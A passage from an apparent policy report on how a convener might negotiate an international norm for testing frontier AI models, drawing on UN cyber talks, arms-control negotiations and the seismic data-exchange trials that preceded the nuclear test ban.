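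The payment doesn't have to go to the most reluctant party. In the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the least ambitious member in talks on a European law to limit pollution from large combustion plants. Hovi and Sprinz describe how other members compensated the countries that had sided with the UK, which was then isolated and chose to make concessions.

### Where the law fails

Hovi and Sprinz accept the logic of the law but argue that it applies less widely than people often claim, partly because many bodies vote. But in a database of international environmental agreements, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of those used in practice. A convener who finds a voting clause in a forum's rules should therefore check whether members have ever used it.

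The law also assumes that if talks fail, each state decides for itself. In an established forum, an earlier agreement may instead stay in force, and states that want less cannot weaken it unless every member agrees. In 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by the United Kingdom tried to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. They failed because changing the treaty required unanimity. Consensus makes a norm hard to remove as well as hard to adopt, so cautious states have a reason to fight over wording that looks harmless.

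The order of decisions can matter too. Suppose one party wants a strong text and another wants a modest one, but each would accept either text over none. If the chair presents the strong text first, the modest party can block it, knowing that the other will accept the modest text next. If the chair presents the modest text first, the party that wants the strong text can block it, and the modest party must then accept the strong text or get nothing. This works only if everyone believes that the chair will not offer a third text, and they have little reason to believe that when they are negotiating a rolling text.

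Underdal's law is even less informative when some parties would rather have no text than a weak one. Suppose E accepts anything from 3 to 9 but refuses anything lower, because a weak norm would let developers advertise that they meet an international standard. A still accepts nothing above 2. No level suits both, so the forum can't reach consensus. A convener therefore has to learn the lowest level each party will accept as well as the highest.

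### What to find out about a forum

The best sign that a consensus forum will agree is that each state that could ruin the agreement prefers some text to none. Speeches are a poor guide to this, because even a delegation ready to compromise has reason to sound firm. It helps to ask what each state would lose if the talks ended. A state will accept more that it dislikes in a text if it values the forum or expects a majority elsewhere to adopt something worse.

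The strongest text a state will accept depends on what it would lose by agreeing. It might have to spend money, give up a weapon or product, or reveal secrets. Leaving the text's legal status open reduces that loss, as it did in the autonomous weapons talks. Compliance checks make every state's promise more believable, but they usually increase the loss because inspectors have to see things a state may want to keep hidden.

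A deadline pushes delegations to reveal their real limits if they lose something by missing it. A skilled chair can find wording that meets every delegation's minimum demands without exceeding what any of them will accept, but only if such wording exists. Outside disputes, such as a war between two participants, take up meeting time and make concessions look weak at home. A rival forum can make a state more willing to let the talks fail, or make delegations embarrassed to finish with nothing.

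### Four rounds of UN cyber talks

States have met in UN groups since 2004 to discuss how governments should behave in cyberspace. Comparing these groups is useful because their results varied while the subject and the consensus rule stayed much the same. *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*, an article from the American Society of International Law, credits them with recognising in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace and with introducing voluntary norms in 2015. The General Assembly called by consensus on all UN members to be guided by the eleven norms. States gave up little by accepting them, because the norms did not prohibit anything that international law allows.

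The next group included 25 states and met four times between August 2016 and June 2017. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2017), its members considered several drafts, including one on the last day, but reached no consensus. Two experts explained their positions that day.

Rodríguez (2017), in *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session*, objected to draft wording that he said treated a malicious cyber operation as an "armed attack", which would allow the victim to use force in self-defence. He also rejected any mention of international humanitarian law, because he thought it would legitimise war in cyberspace. Markoff (2017), the American expert, wanted the report to address these same subjects. Her *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* called for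 clear statements on humanitarian law, self-defence and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take against another state's wrongdoing. She said that a report without a clear position would send a "potentially destabilizing signal". The least the United States would accept was more than Cuba would allow, so the group could not agree on a report. According to Markoff, the experts had reached common understandings on voluntary norms and confidence-building, but without a report these were lost too.

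Observers have offered other explanations. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, blamed problems with expanding membership, format and timing. Rodríguez also complained about the lack of time, but only for discussing future work. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that the chair kept the group open and circulated a revised text in July, and that this also failed. More time was therefore probably not enough. The same article also cites a worse international climate and disputes over the law. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) argues that some states deliberately politicised law that was already well accepted. That may be right, but the chair still needed the consent of the states that disputed the law.

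A new group agreed on a report in May 2021. Seventeen of its 25 members had also sat in the failed group, including China, Russia and the United States, but Cuba did not return. Its report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021), has about nine pages on the voluntary norms and about one on international law. States that wanted to explain in detail how the law applies could do so in a separate compendium of national views, which the other members did not have to endorse. The change of members and the compendium both removed obstacles, but one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

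This group also had a rival, but in this case competition did not prevent agreement. In 2018 the General Assembly had set up a second cyber group, open to every UN member. Cuba had asked for such a group in 2017, and its *73 UNGA* (2019) welcomed the new one. The open group adopted its report by consensus in March 2021. The smaller group adopted its own eleven weeks later and welcomed the open group's report.

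A second open group worked from 2021 to July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Between 71 and 92 states spoke at each of its eleven sessions (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026, *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*). The group succeeded, which suggests that a larger membership was not enough to cause the failure in 2017. Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit the success to Gafoor's gradual approach, the technical reports of UN staff, and the delegates, some of whom mediated quietly between opponents. Before each session, Gafoor sent delegations a list of questions so that they prepared answers to the same points.

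The group paid for agreement by cutting its text. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the successive drafts:

- The chair removed a sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force, as Russia, Cuba and Iran had asked.
- The final report did not mention international humanitarian law or human rights law, although dozens of states wanted both.
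- States put off a checklist for carrying out the eleven norms, which the chair had first proposed for adoption.
- They also put off a UN fund to help poorer countries.

On 10 July 2025, the day before adoption, the United States said it could not agree to a report that set up a working group on international law, because some states would use the group to push for new binding rules. The chair's latest draft had already dropped the group. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that he heard the remaining complaints, promised a paper with "surgical fixes" by nine that evening, and scheduled adoption for ten the next morning. He reminded delegations that the UN never adopts a perfect document by consensus. They could put their objections on record in statements, which the United Nations later collected in its *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025).

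The United States refused a report without clear legal statements in 2017 but accepted one in 2025, most likely because failure would by then have had worse consequences. The 2025 report created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, and Gafoor (2025), in a letter on the eve of adoption, asked delegations for "utmost flexibility" so that the work could move smoothly into it. States had earlier backed competing proposals for what should follow the group, and without a report they might have ended up with two rival forums again. The lack of clear legal statements was also easier to accept because states reaffirmed the earlier consensus reports, as the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* records.

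Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) calls the report a major achievement but says that the concessions made to reach agreement raise serious concerns. One concession let any state object to the participation of organisations that lack formal UN status. According to Hakmeh and Kaspar's *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026), 50 of 92 applicants were blocked in the first year, 43 of them by Russia.

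The argument over binding rules also returned. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, Russia proposed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee that favoured a binding treaty, and Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the new forum from outside. Russia called the accusations unfounded and said the resolution's wording was neutral.

### Blinding lasers, biological weapons and the Conference on Disarmament

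The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers shows how a ban can succeed when it requires states to give up little. States adopted it in October 1995, at a conference that failed to agree on new rules for mines. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies could keep their laser range-finders and target designators, and Article 3 excludes blindness that is only a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers. The protocol does not ban manufacture or provide for inspections. Few armed forces depended on blinding lasers, and the United States had dropped its opposition shortly before the conference. The protocol was legally binding from the start, so states do not always need to leave the legal status of a text open to reach agreement.

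Negotiators on biological weapons attempted something much more demanding. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995 a group of its member states negotiated a binding protocol to add one. In spring 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced the working draft, which was full of bracketed passages still in dispute, with a compromise text of about 200 pages. It required states to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

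In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that amendments could not fix it. It argued that the protocol would not reliably detect cheating, yet would expose work on defences against biological weapons and companies' confidential information. The talks stopped, although the group had hoped to finish before a review conference later that year. Neither the chair's compromise nor the approaching conference changed the US view that the draft carried large risks for little benefit.

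The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has been deadlocked for much longer. Its 65 members have not negotiated a treaty since 1996, when they finished work on a nuclear test ban but could not adopt the text because India objected. Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, because it believes India has a larger stockpile, which a ban on future production alone would leave in place. Other members have made talks on one subject depend on progress on another, such as weapons in space.

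The Conference's procedures make this worse. The Conference has no end date, and its programme of work lapses each year, so one member can stop the work again every January. In May 2009 the members adopted a programme by consensus but then could not agree on how to carry it out. The presidency also changes every four weeks, and a 2016 United Nations record lists six presidents that year. No president has long enough to do what Gafoor did over four years. Still, the consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the same body completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under it in 1992.

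A convener checking a forum's record should not count adopted reports as agreements on substance. According to the United Nations' *Concluding Session, Disarmament Commission Approves by Consensus Draft Reports to General Assembly* (2025), the UN Disarmament Commission, which only makes recommendations, approved all its reports after three weeks of discussion. But the chair of its nuclear working group hoped his paper would help substantive discussions begin the following year.

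### The cases side by side

| Factor | Lasers, 1995 | Cyber, 2015 | Cyber, 2017 | Cyber, 2021 | Cyber, 2025 | Biological weapons, 2001 | Conference on Disarmament, since 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key states prefer some text to none | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cost of the text | Low | Low | High, because of the legal wording | Low | Low after cuts | High | High |
| Legal status | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary, but with disputed statements of law | Voluntary | Voluntary; binding rules left for later | Binding | Binding treaties sought |
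| Compliance checks | None | None | None | None | None | Central | Disputed |
| End date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Target only | None |
| Chair | Not decisive | Not decisive | Praised by Markoff, but failed | Long informal consultations | Gradual approach over four years | Drafted a compromise, but failed | Six a year |
| Outside quarrels | Few | Milder | Serious | Serious | Severe | Some | Severe |
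| Rival forum | None | None | None yet | Yes | Feared | None | General Assembly |
| Outcome | Protocol | Eleven norms | No report | Report | Report and permanent forum | Abandoned | No treaty |

There are too few cases here to prove causes. There are more factors than outcomes, so several explanations fit equally well, and the four cyber groups are not independent of one another. The top row matches the results perfectly, but that is partly circular, because the clearest evidence of what a state preferred is often what it did on the last day. The entries on chairs and outside quarrels are judgements.

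The table is better at ruling out simple claims. An end date is not enough to produce agreement. The 2017 cyber group had one and still failed to agree. Bad relations between major powers do not always prevent agreement, since the 2025 group reached consensus during the war in Ukraine. None of the agreements in the table includes compliance checks, which suggests that checks make consensus harder. They do not make it impossible, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, even of private chemical plants.

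### What carries over to AI testing

The method of comparing floors and ceilings applies directly here, and the 2025 cyber talks suggest where some ceilings are. Digital Watch reports that many developing countries wanted to stress the dangers of AI, while the United States and Israel warned against too much attention to risks. The European Union did not want to duplicate work on AI in other forums. The chair shortened the paragraph on AI. The final text recognised the need for safe and secure AI systems and training data, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN talks, but this falls far short of specifying which tests to run.

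The choice of forum can itself be an obstacle to agreement. The United States holds that the UN is not the right place to debate superintelligence in the military domain, according to PressAfrik. A convener should find out whether the key states accept the forum before asking what text they would accept.

The weapons cases are least helpful on who controls the technology. A government that gave up blinding lasers could order its own armed forces to comply. But private companies hold the most capable AI systems, and a government with no law to compel them can promise only what they are willing to do. In the five-party example, C accepts a text at 6, where an outside tester repeats the tests. If C's main developer refuses to admit outside testers and C cannot force it to, C cannot deliver a text at 6, even if its diplomats accept one. A convener should therefore ask each government what it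 would accept and what it could deliver.

Concerns about trade secrets, which complicated the biological weapons talks, could also hinder agreement on AI testing. A tester may ask for a model without its safeguards, or for details of how the company trained it, and the results may reveal weaknesses that attackers or competitors could exploit. But AI testing can expose less than a laboratory inspection, since a tester can run a capture-the-flag exercise remotely without obtaining a copy of the model. Testers also need to keep their exact tasks secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar conflict by giving inspectors access under confidentiality rules that the chemical industry had helped work out.

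AI also changes faster than the subjects of most arms control talks. Dominioni and Persi Paoli list the worldwide spread of large language models among the events that changed the cyber discussions while the group was still meeting. If a group on AI testing spends its first year choosing which skills to test, every new model may pass some of those tests by the time the group adopts a report.

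## Choosing the participants and the decision rule

Before anyone drafts a testing norm, the convener has to decide who may object and what happens when someone does. A full veto is much more workable among ten like-minded governments than in a body open to every UN member. But a convener who wants a rival power to take part may have to offer it a veto.

### The case for a small group

In 2009 the writer Moisés Naím popularised the word "minilateralism" for bringing together the smallest number of countries that can make a large difference to a problem. This approach suits AI testing because few governments can test AI systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report, assessed 24 countries from public evidence and found that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for safety audits and for red-teaming, in which testers attack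 a system to find its weaknesses. In a universal forum, many delegations would be negotiating about testing that nobody in their government has done.

Members of a small group can also share material they would not publish. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test data on chemical, biological and cyber dangers. Ten institutes can agree on security rules for exchanging such material, but it is hard to imagine 190 governments doing so.

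Small groups also tend to be faster. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief written before the Paris summit of February 2025, argues that a core group of leading AI countries can reach concrete results more easily, while universal membership risks watering them down. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that the UN's work on AI has produced relatively few concrete results and commitments. But open groups can also succeed, as the open UN cyber group did in 2025.

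The case for a small group is weaker because a testing norm is voluntary. In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that states often choose soft law, meaning agreements that are not fully binding, because it is quicker to negotiate and requires them to give up less sovereignty. Reluctant states lose less by joining a voluntary norm, so a larger forum has a better chance of reaching consensus than it would on a binding rule. Critics of soft law reply that governments can sign such agreements, claim progress and change nothing.

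### The case for a universal forum

A frontier model can harm people in countries that had no part in building it. If only the countries with developers write the tests, the tests may miss dangers that matter mainly elsewhere. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the Network, the group of government testing bodies, agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Governments outside the Network often know more about these differences than its members do.

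Legitimacy also affects whether anyone follows the norm. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that a club of aligned countries decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. A government that had no say in a norm can call it a rich countries' rule and write its own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference report. Its stated purposes include safe AI. There is no evidence that exclusion from the Network led to the new organisation, but a convener can no longer assume that countries left out of one forum have no alternative.

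Clubs have another weakness if outsiders gain as much as members. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2015 that a climate club would hold together only if its members put tariffs on countries that stayed out. A testing club would more naturally offer a reward. Its members could accept each other's results, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in each member's market. The reward would be worth little if the members had small markets or did not require tests.

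In 2012, the political theorist Robyn Eckersley proposed a compromise for climate talks, a small group that would include the states most capable of acting, those most responsible for the problem and those most vulnerable to it. For AI, the group would include the countries with developers, plus a few that rely on foreign models and have weak defences against threats such as cyberattacks.

A convener can also have a small group write a norm and a wider group endorse it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that AI safety institutes will harmonise tests through practical work while summits settle policy. This is the most promising arrangement because it uses each kind of forum for what it does well. But outsiders will see endorsement as a formality unless they can still change the text, so the small group should publish its drafts, answer comments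 and say in advance how new members can join.

### How much the number of participants matters

Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others. With ten participants, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With 128, the number of parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), it is 0.98¹²⁸, or about 8%. This seems to be a decisive argument for a small group.

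But states don't object independently. Many follow an ally or a regional group, and most will not block a text alone over a small complaint. The same few states tend to do the blocking, and only five voted against the UN's October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons. The table shows how much the answer depends on whether objections are independent. Its figures are again invented.

| Assumption | Chance of agreement among 10 | Chance of agreement among 128 |
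|---|---|---|
| Each objects independently, with probability 2% | 82% | 8% |
| Either all object or none does, with probability 2% that all do | 98% | 98% |
| Three powerful states each object with probability 20%, the rest with probability 0.1% | 51% | 45% |
| The same, but without the three powerful states | 99% | 88% (125 parties) |

In the third row, reducing the group from 128 to ten raises the chance of agreement by only six percentage points, because the three powerful states are still in it. Leaving those states out raises the chance far more, but if they are where companies build frontier models, the agreement covers very little.

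The probabilities also change during the talks. The CCW's expert group, open to all 128 parties, agreed on a text in September 2026. One success proves little, since an event with an 8% chance happens about once in thirteen tries. But the chair and the delegations had first removed many of the passages that states would have blocked, which makes each state less likely to object but weakens the text. Some parties also don't attend. Only 85 took part in the CCW's 2025 meeting, and with 85 participants the simple model gives about an 18% chance of agreement.

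A large membership still has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Hearing everyone takes longer, and a small state with an unrelated complaint gains a veto. But a convener should worry more about who is likely to object than about how many delegations will attend.

### Which developers each group would reach

A government can most easily influence developers headquartered in its country, so the next table uses headquarters location as its test. The lists are incomplete, and people disagree about which smaller companies are at the frontier.

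| Group of states | Developers with headquarters there | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (United States); Mistral (France); Cohere (Canada) | China, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| The Network's members | The same, plus Naver and Samsung (South Korea) | China, United Arab Emirates |
| The Network without the United States | Mistral, Cohere, Naver, Samsung | Nearly all the leading developers |
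| United States and China | The seven American companies; DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot (China) | France, Canada, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| The core group that Velasco and colleagues suggest | All of the above, plus G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) | Few at present |
| All UN members | All | None on paper |

Velasco and colleagues would choose their core group by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its concentration of experts, its rules on AI and its jurisdiction over leading developers. They name sixteen possible members, including China, India, the United States and the European Union.

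The United States and China account for most of the developers in the table. The other members of the Network add few companies, but they contribute testers, languages and customers. Customers matter because a government can regulate a foreign company that sells in its market, as the European Union does. This works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because threatening to shut the developer out of the market does little about copies already on users' own computers.

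For a forum built around the Network, adding China would therefore improve coverage the most, but it would also bring in the rivalry most likely to produce an objection. The current American government would probably object to Chinese membership itself. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

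### The forums that exist

The United Kingdom coordinates the Network, whose ten members are nine countries and the European Union, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions. For example, when participants in a December 2025 meeting did not agree on how flexible templates for test reports should be, the members listed that as an open question and published the points they had settled. An objection therefore removes one item without blocking the whole document. This works for technical advice because each point is useful without the others. It would work less well for a political bargain, where one state accepts a clause only because another state accepts a different one.

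The Network (NAAIMES) also has a narrow remit. Its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that software can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. Members plan to turn to agents next.

At the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the host decides whom to invite. Velasco and colleagues count 28 guests at Bletchley, including the European Union, and more than 90 countries expected in Paris. Each government then decides whether to sign the declaration. China signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul Declaration in 2024 and signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris. No refusal stopped other governments from signing, so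 open signature gives no country a veto. The drawback is that the declaration does not apply to countries that don't sign, which in Paris included the United States, the country with the most frontier developers.

The G7 began its Hiroshima process in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct under which developers should test advanced systems, including by red-teaming, and use outside testers as well as their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a system for companies to report how they apply the code.

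The UN has a scientific panel, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity, and a global dialogue for governments and others. According to the World Internet Conference report, the panel's preliminary report and the first dialogue, held in Geneva, both date from July 2026. Neither body was set up to write test procedures. The panel could still help a convener, because governments outside the Network may trust its account of the evidence more than one from American or British testers.

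The smallest forum has only two members, the United States and China. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said it would next meet by November. The two sides also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

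On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In late November, the two governments' exchange on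 testing was therefore still a stated plan.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Other experts in the same report said that even a first exchange on incidents, safety practices and risks would be worthwhile. That seems right, but a private exchange between two governments would not create a norm for anyone else.

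Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". A convener might conclude that the current American government will discuss testing directly with China but resist doing so in a UN forum.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). They pay for independent safety research through a fund and share information with each other, though few details of how they do so are public.

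| Forum | Members | How it decides | Developers' role | Remit on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Publishes what members agree on; lists the rest as open questions | Join technical discussions | Test methods, so far mainly automated tests |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Each state chooses whether to sign | Attend; make separate commitments | Political; no test procedures |
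| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven countries and the European Union | Agreement of all members | Apply a code and report voluntarily | Calls for internal and external testing |
| UN panel and global dialogue | Forty experts; all UN members | Panel writes reports; dialogue is for discussion | Can contribute, with no power to block | Evidence and policy; no test procedures |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | No seat announced | Exchange of practices on testing before release |
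| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies in November 2025 | The companies decide; governments have no vote | Full members | Safety research and shared information |

No forum in the table includes both the American and Chinese governments and has a remit to write test procedures. A convener would have to extend an existing forum or link two. Linking is probably easier, since the Network could send its published methods to the US–China dialogue without either body admitting a new member.

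### Where developers sit

Developers know how their models work, control access to them and would have to carry out much of what the norm requires. They also have money at stake. States usually decide whether companies may take part, so the convener has to persuade both governments and companies to accept whatever role developers have.

A developer with full participant status can object to a proposal just as a state can. Velasco and colleagues suggest adding the leading companies to their core group to bring in expertise and make the companies more willing to carry out the group's decisions. Under consensus, however, a company could block a test that it expected its next model to fail. Large companies might also favour expensive tests that smaller rivals could not afford. If companies must be members, the convener can let them speak and propose wording but allow only governments to block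 decisions.

A developer that signs a text promises to follow it but gets no vote on what states adopt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twenty companies have signed the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments since 2024, including the Chinese firms Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu signed at the summit itself, although China did not sign the governments' declaration there. This supports the argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies work across borders more readily than governments do, though not always, since the Frontier Model Forum has only American members. Signatories have a conflict of interest because they get good publicity for signing, before they have done anything, and so prefer promises that match what they already do. Governments should therefore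 write the text first and ask for signatures afterwards.

Velasco and colleagues would give companies observer status if membership is limited to countries. An observer has no veto, but it learns early what governments plan and can lobby its own government to object on its behalf. The forum can reduce this advantage by giving civil society observers the same documents at the same time and publishing all written comments. It should also define observers' rights in its founding rules, to avoid the kind of dispute that held up the CCW's Review Conference.

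A technical adviser answers the drafters' questions, such as whether a company can give an outside tester a version of a model without its safeguards. Governments can't easily check the answers, so an adviser may call something impossible when it is only expensive. An adviser may also learn enough about the test to help their company train a model to pass it. To reduce these risks, the chair can put the same written question to two competing developers and an independent evaluator, ask each to declare its interests, and keep the test tasks from all three.

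A developer can advise while the norms are being drafted and sign them at the end. These two roles give governments most of what they need from the developer, and neither lets it veto a test that it will later have to take.

### Rules that soften a veto

A convener who needs a reluctant state may have to accept consensus, but can limit the damage an objection does by requiring written reasons. By a fixed date, the objector has to name the clause, explain the harm it expects and suggest wording that would remove the objection. If it gives no reasons, the chair records a reservation and the text goes ahead. The chair does not judge whether the reasons are good, so states keep more control than engineers do under rough consensus. A determined state will get around this by writing "national security", so the rule mainly helps with milder objections, where a delegation dislikes a sentence but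 hasn't worked out what it would accept instead.

Opt-outs let a state reject one clause and accept the others. Suppose ten states consider a norm with four clauses: test before release, report the results to the home government, admit an outside tester, and share results with other members. The state whose companies train 60% of frontier models refuses to admit an outside tester. Under ordinary consensus, the group must drop that clause or lose the whole text. With an opt-out, that clause still covers the other 40% of models, and the remaining three clauses cover all of them.

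However, the opt-out can spread if the other nine governments resent the exemption. To prevent this, the group can decide that a clause takes effect only when the states accepting it account for, say, 70% of frontier models. In this example, the clause would not take effect until the largest state accepted it, but its text would be ready. Similarly, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change could enter into force only once the industrialised countries that had ratified it accounted for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

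The group should also set a minimum that no member can opt out of, as the CCW does with its two-protocol minimum. For a testing norm, the minimum might be testing before release and publishing a list of the tests run. Without this minimum, a government could claim to support the norm while rejecting everything in it.

Decision rules are easiest to agree on before the first draft exists, when states do not yet know which of them will want to object. A few forums use a rule known as consensus minus one, which allows them to adopt a decision despite a single objection. A state that is home to most of the leading developers is unlikely to join a forum with this rule, because the forum could adopt a norm for those companies over that state's objection.

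## Running joint tests before writing the norm

Once a forum has settled who belongs and how it decides, its experts can run the same test and compare results before drafting a norm. Governments agree to joint tests more readily than to negotiations because a test does not oblige anyone to act on the results. A government that would never promise to delay a model scoring above 50% may still let its technicians find out how well they can measure the score.

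After joint tests, negotiators have a method that several countries have already used. They also know how far competent teams can differ when measuring the same thing, and they have colleagues in other governments who have worked through such differences. The best precedent comes from efforts to detect underground nuclear explosions.

### Seismologists in Geneva

From the mid-1950s many governments wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they disagreed about whether anyone could detect a secret test. Underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the earth. Analysts can work out where and when an event happened from the times its waves reached several stations. Its depth and the mix of wave types help them tell an explosion from an earthquake. No country has stations everywhere, so each needs data from the others.

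Sweden proposed a group to study the problem, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976. The Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists, met once or twice a year until 1996. Its mandate was to specify a system for exchanging seismic data, but not to judge whether that system would be good enough to verify a ban. This limit let American and Soviet scientists keep working together after their governments' own test ban talks lapsed in 1980.

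The group worked only on paper for its first eight years. Its March 1984 report included a draft operations manual for data centres and draft instructions for a worldwide exercise. The group then ran three trials, each called a Group of Scientific Experts Technical Test (GSETT).

| Trial | Took part | What it tested | What went wrong | What the group changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1, October to December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Daily exchange of measurements, such as arrival times, over the world's weather telecommunications network | Some messages went missing; many measurements matched no known event; the southern hemisphere had few stations | Added the exchange of full recordings |
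| GSETT-2, April to June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | Exchange of measurements and recordings, with daily event bulletins from four data centres | The centres had to reconcile separate results; the work was heavy; coverage was still uneven | Moved to a single data centre |
| GSETT-3, from January 1995 | More than 40 countries | Continuous transmission from the main stations to one centre near Washington | Some planned stations and links were not ready, which left gaps | Handed the design over to the treaty's organisation |

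In 1984 the data centres mostly received numbers that someone had read off a recording, so when a number looked wrong, they could not check it against the original. The group published its findings in 1986 and a new technical design in 1989, and in 1991 it tested exchanging the recordings themselves.

In a progress report, the Group of Scientific Experts called that trial unprecedented in many respects, because of its complex telecommunications and the speed at which the centres produced daily bulletins. The group added that it could not have run the trial without detailed instructions, the right equipment and preliminary tests. It also thanked the World Meteorological Organization, whose network carried data for the trial. At the invitation of the Conference on Disarmament, a satellite organisation explained to the group what it could offer a future system. Fewer countries took part in the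 trial than in 1984, perhaps because each one had to do more.

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a test ban in January 1994, while the Group of Scientific Experts was planning its last trial. According to the abstract of *GSETT 3* (1994), the group wanted an "operationally realistic" test. In March 1994 it gave the negotiators a report on seismic monitoring and the planned trial (Group of Scientific Experts, 1994). In August 1996, with the treaty text almost settled, it reported on what the running trial meant for the treaty's own monitoring system. The negotiators could therefore base technical duties on a system that was already working.

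The treaty adopted much of the design. Its monitoring system has a single data centre, in Vienna, which receives continuous data from 50 primary seismic stations and requests data from 120 auxiliary ones. Engineers moved software from the trial's centre to Vienna in stages until 2002. The treaty also kept the division of labour, in which the centre supplies data and analysis but each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. *The GSE Story*, a 2025 keynote by Console, calls the group's work the "conceptual development" of the treaty's verification system. That system also uses sensors for underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactivity, which the group had not developed to the same degree.

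The working contacts also lasted. Svein Mykkeltveit joined the group as a Norwegian delegate in 1986 and helped lead the planning of GSETT-3. According to NORSAR, the Norwegian research institute where he worked, he served from 1997 to 2019 in the working group on verification that prepared for the treaty.

The end of the Cold War did more than the trials to bring about the political decision to negotiate, and the group had been at work for more than seventeen years when the talks opened. But the negotiators then finished in under three years, and they would probably have needed longer if they had also had to invent the monitoring system.

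### Three institutes and one model, November 2024

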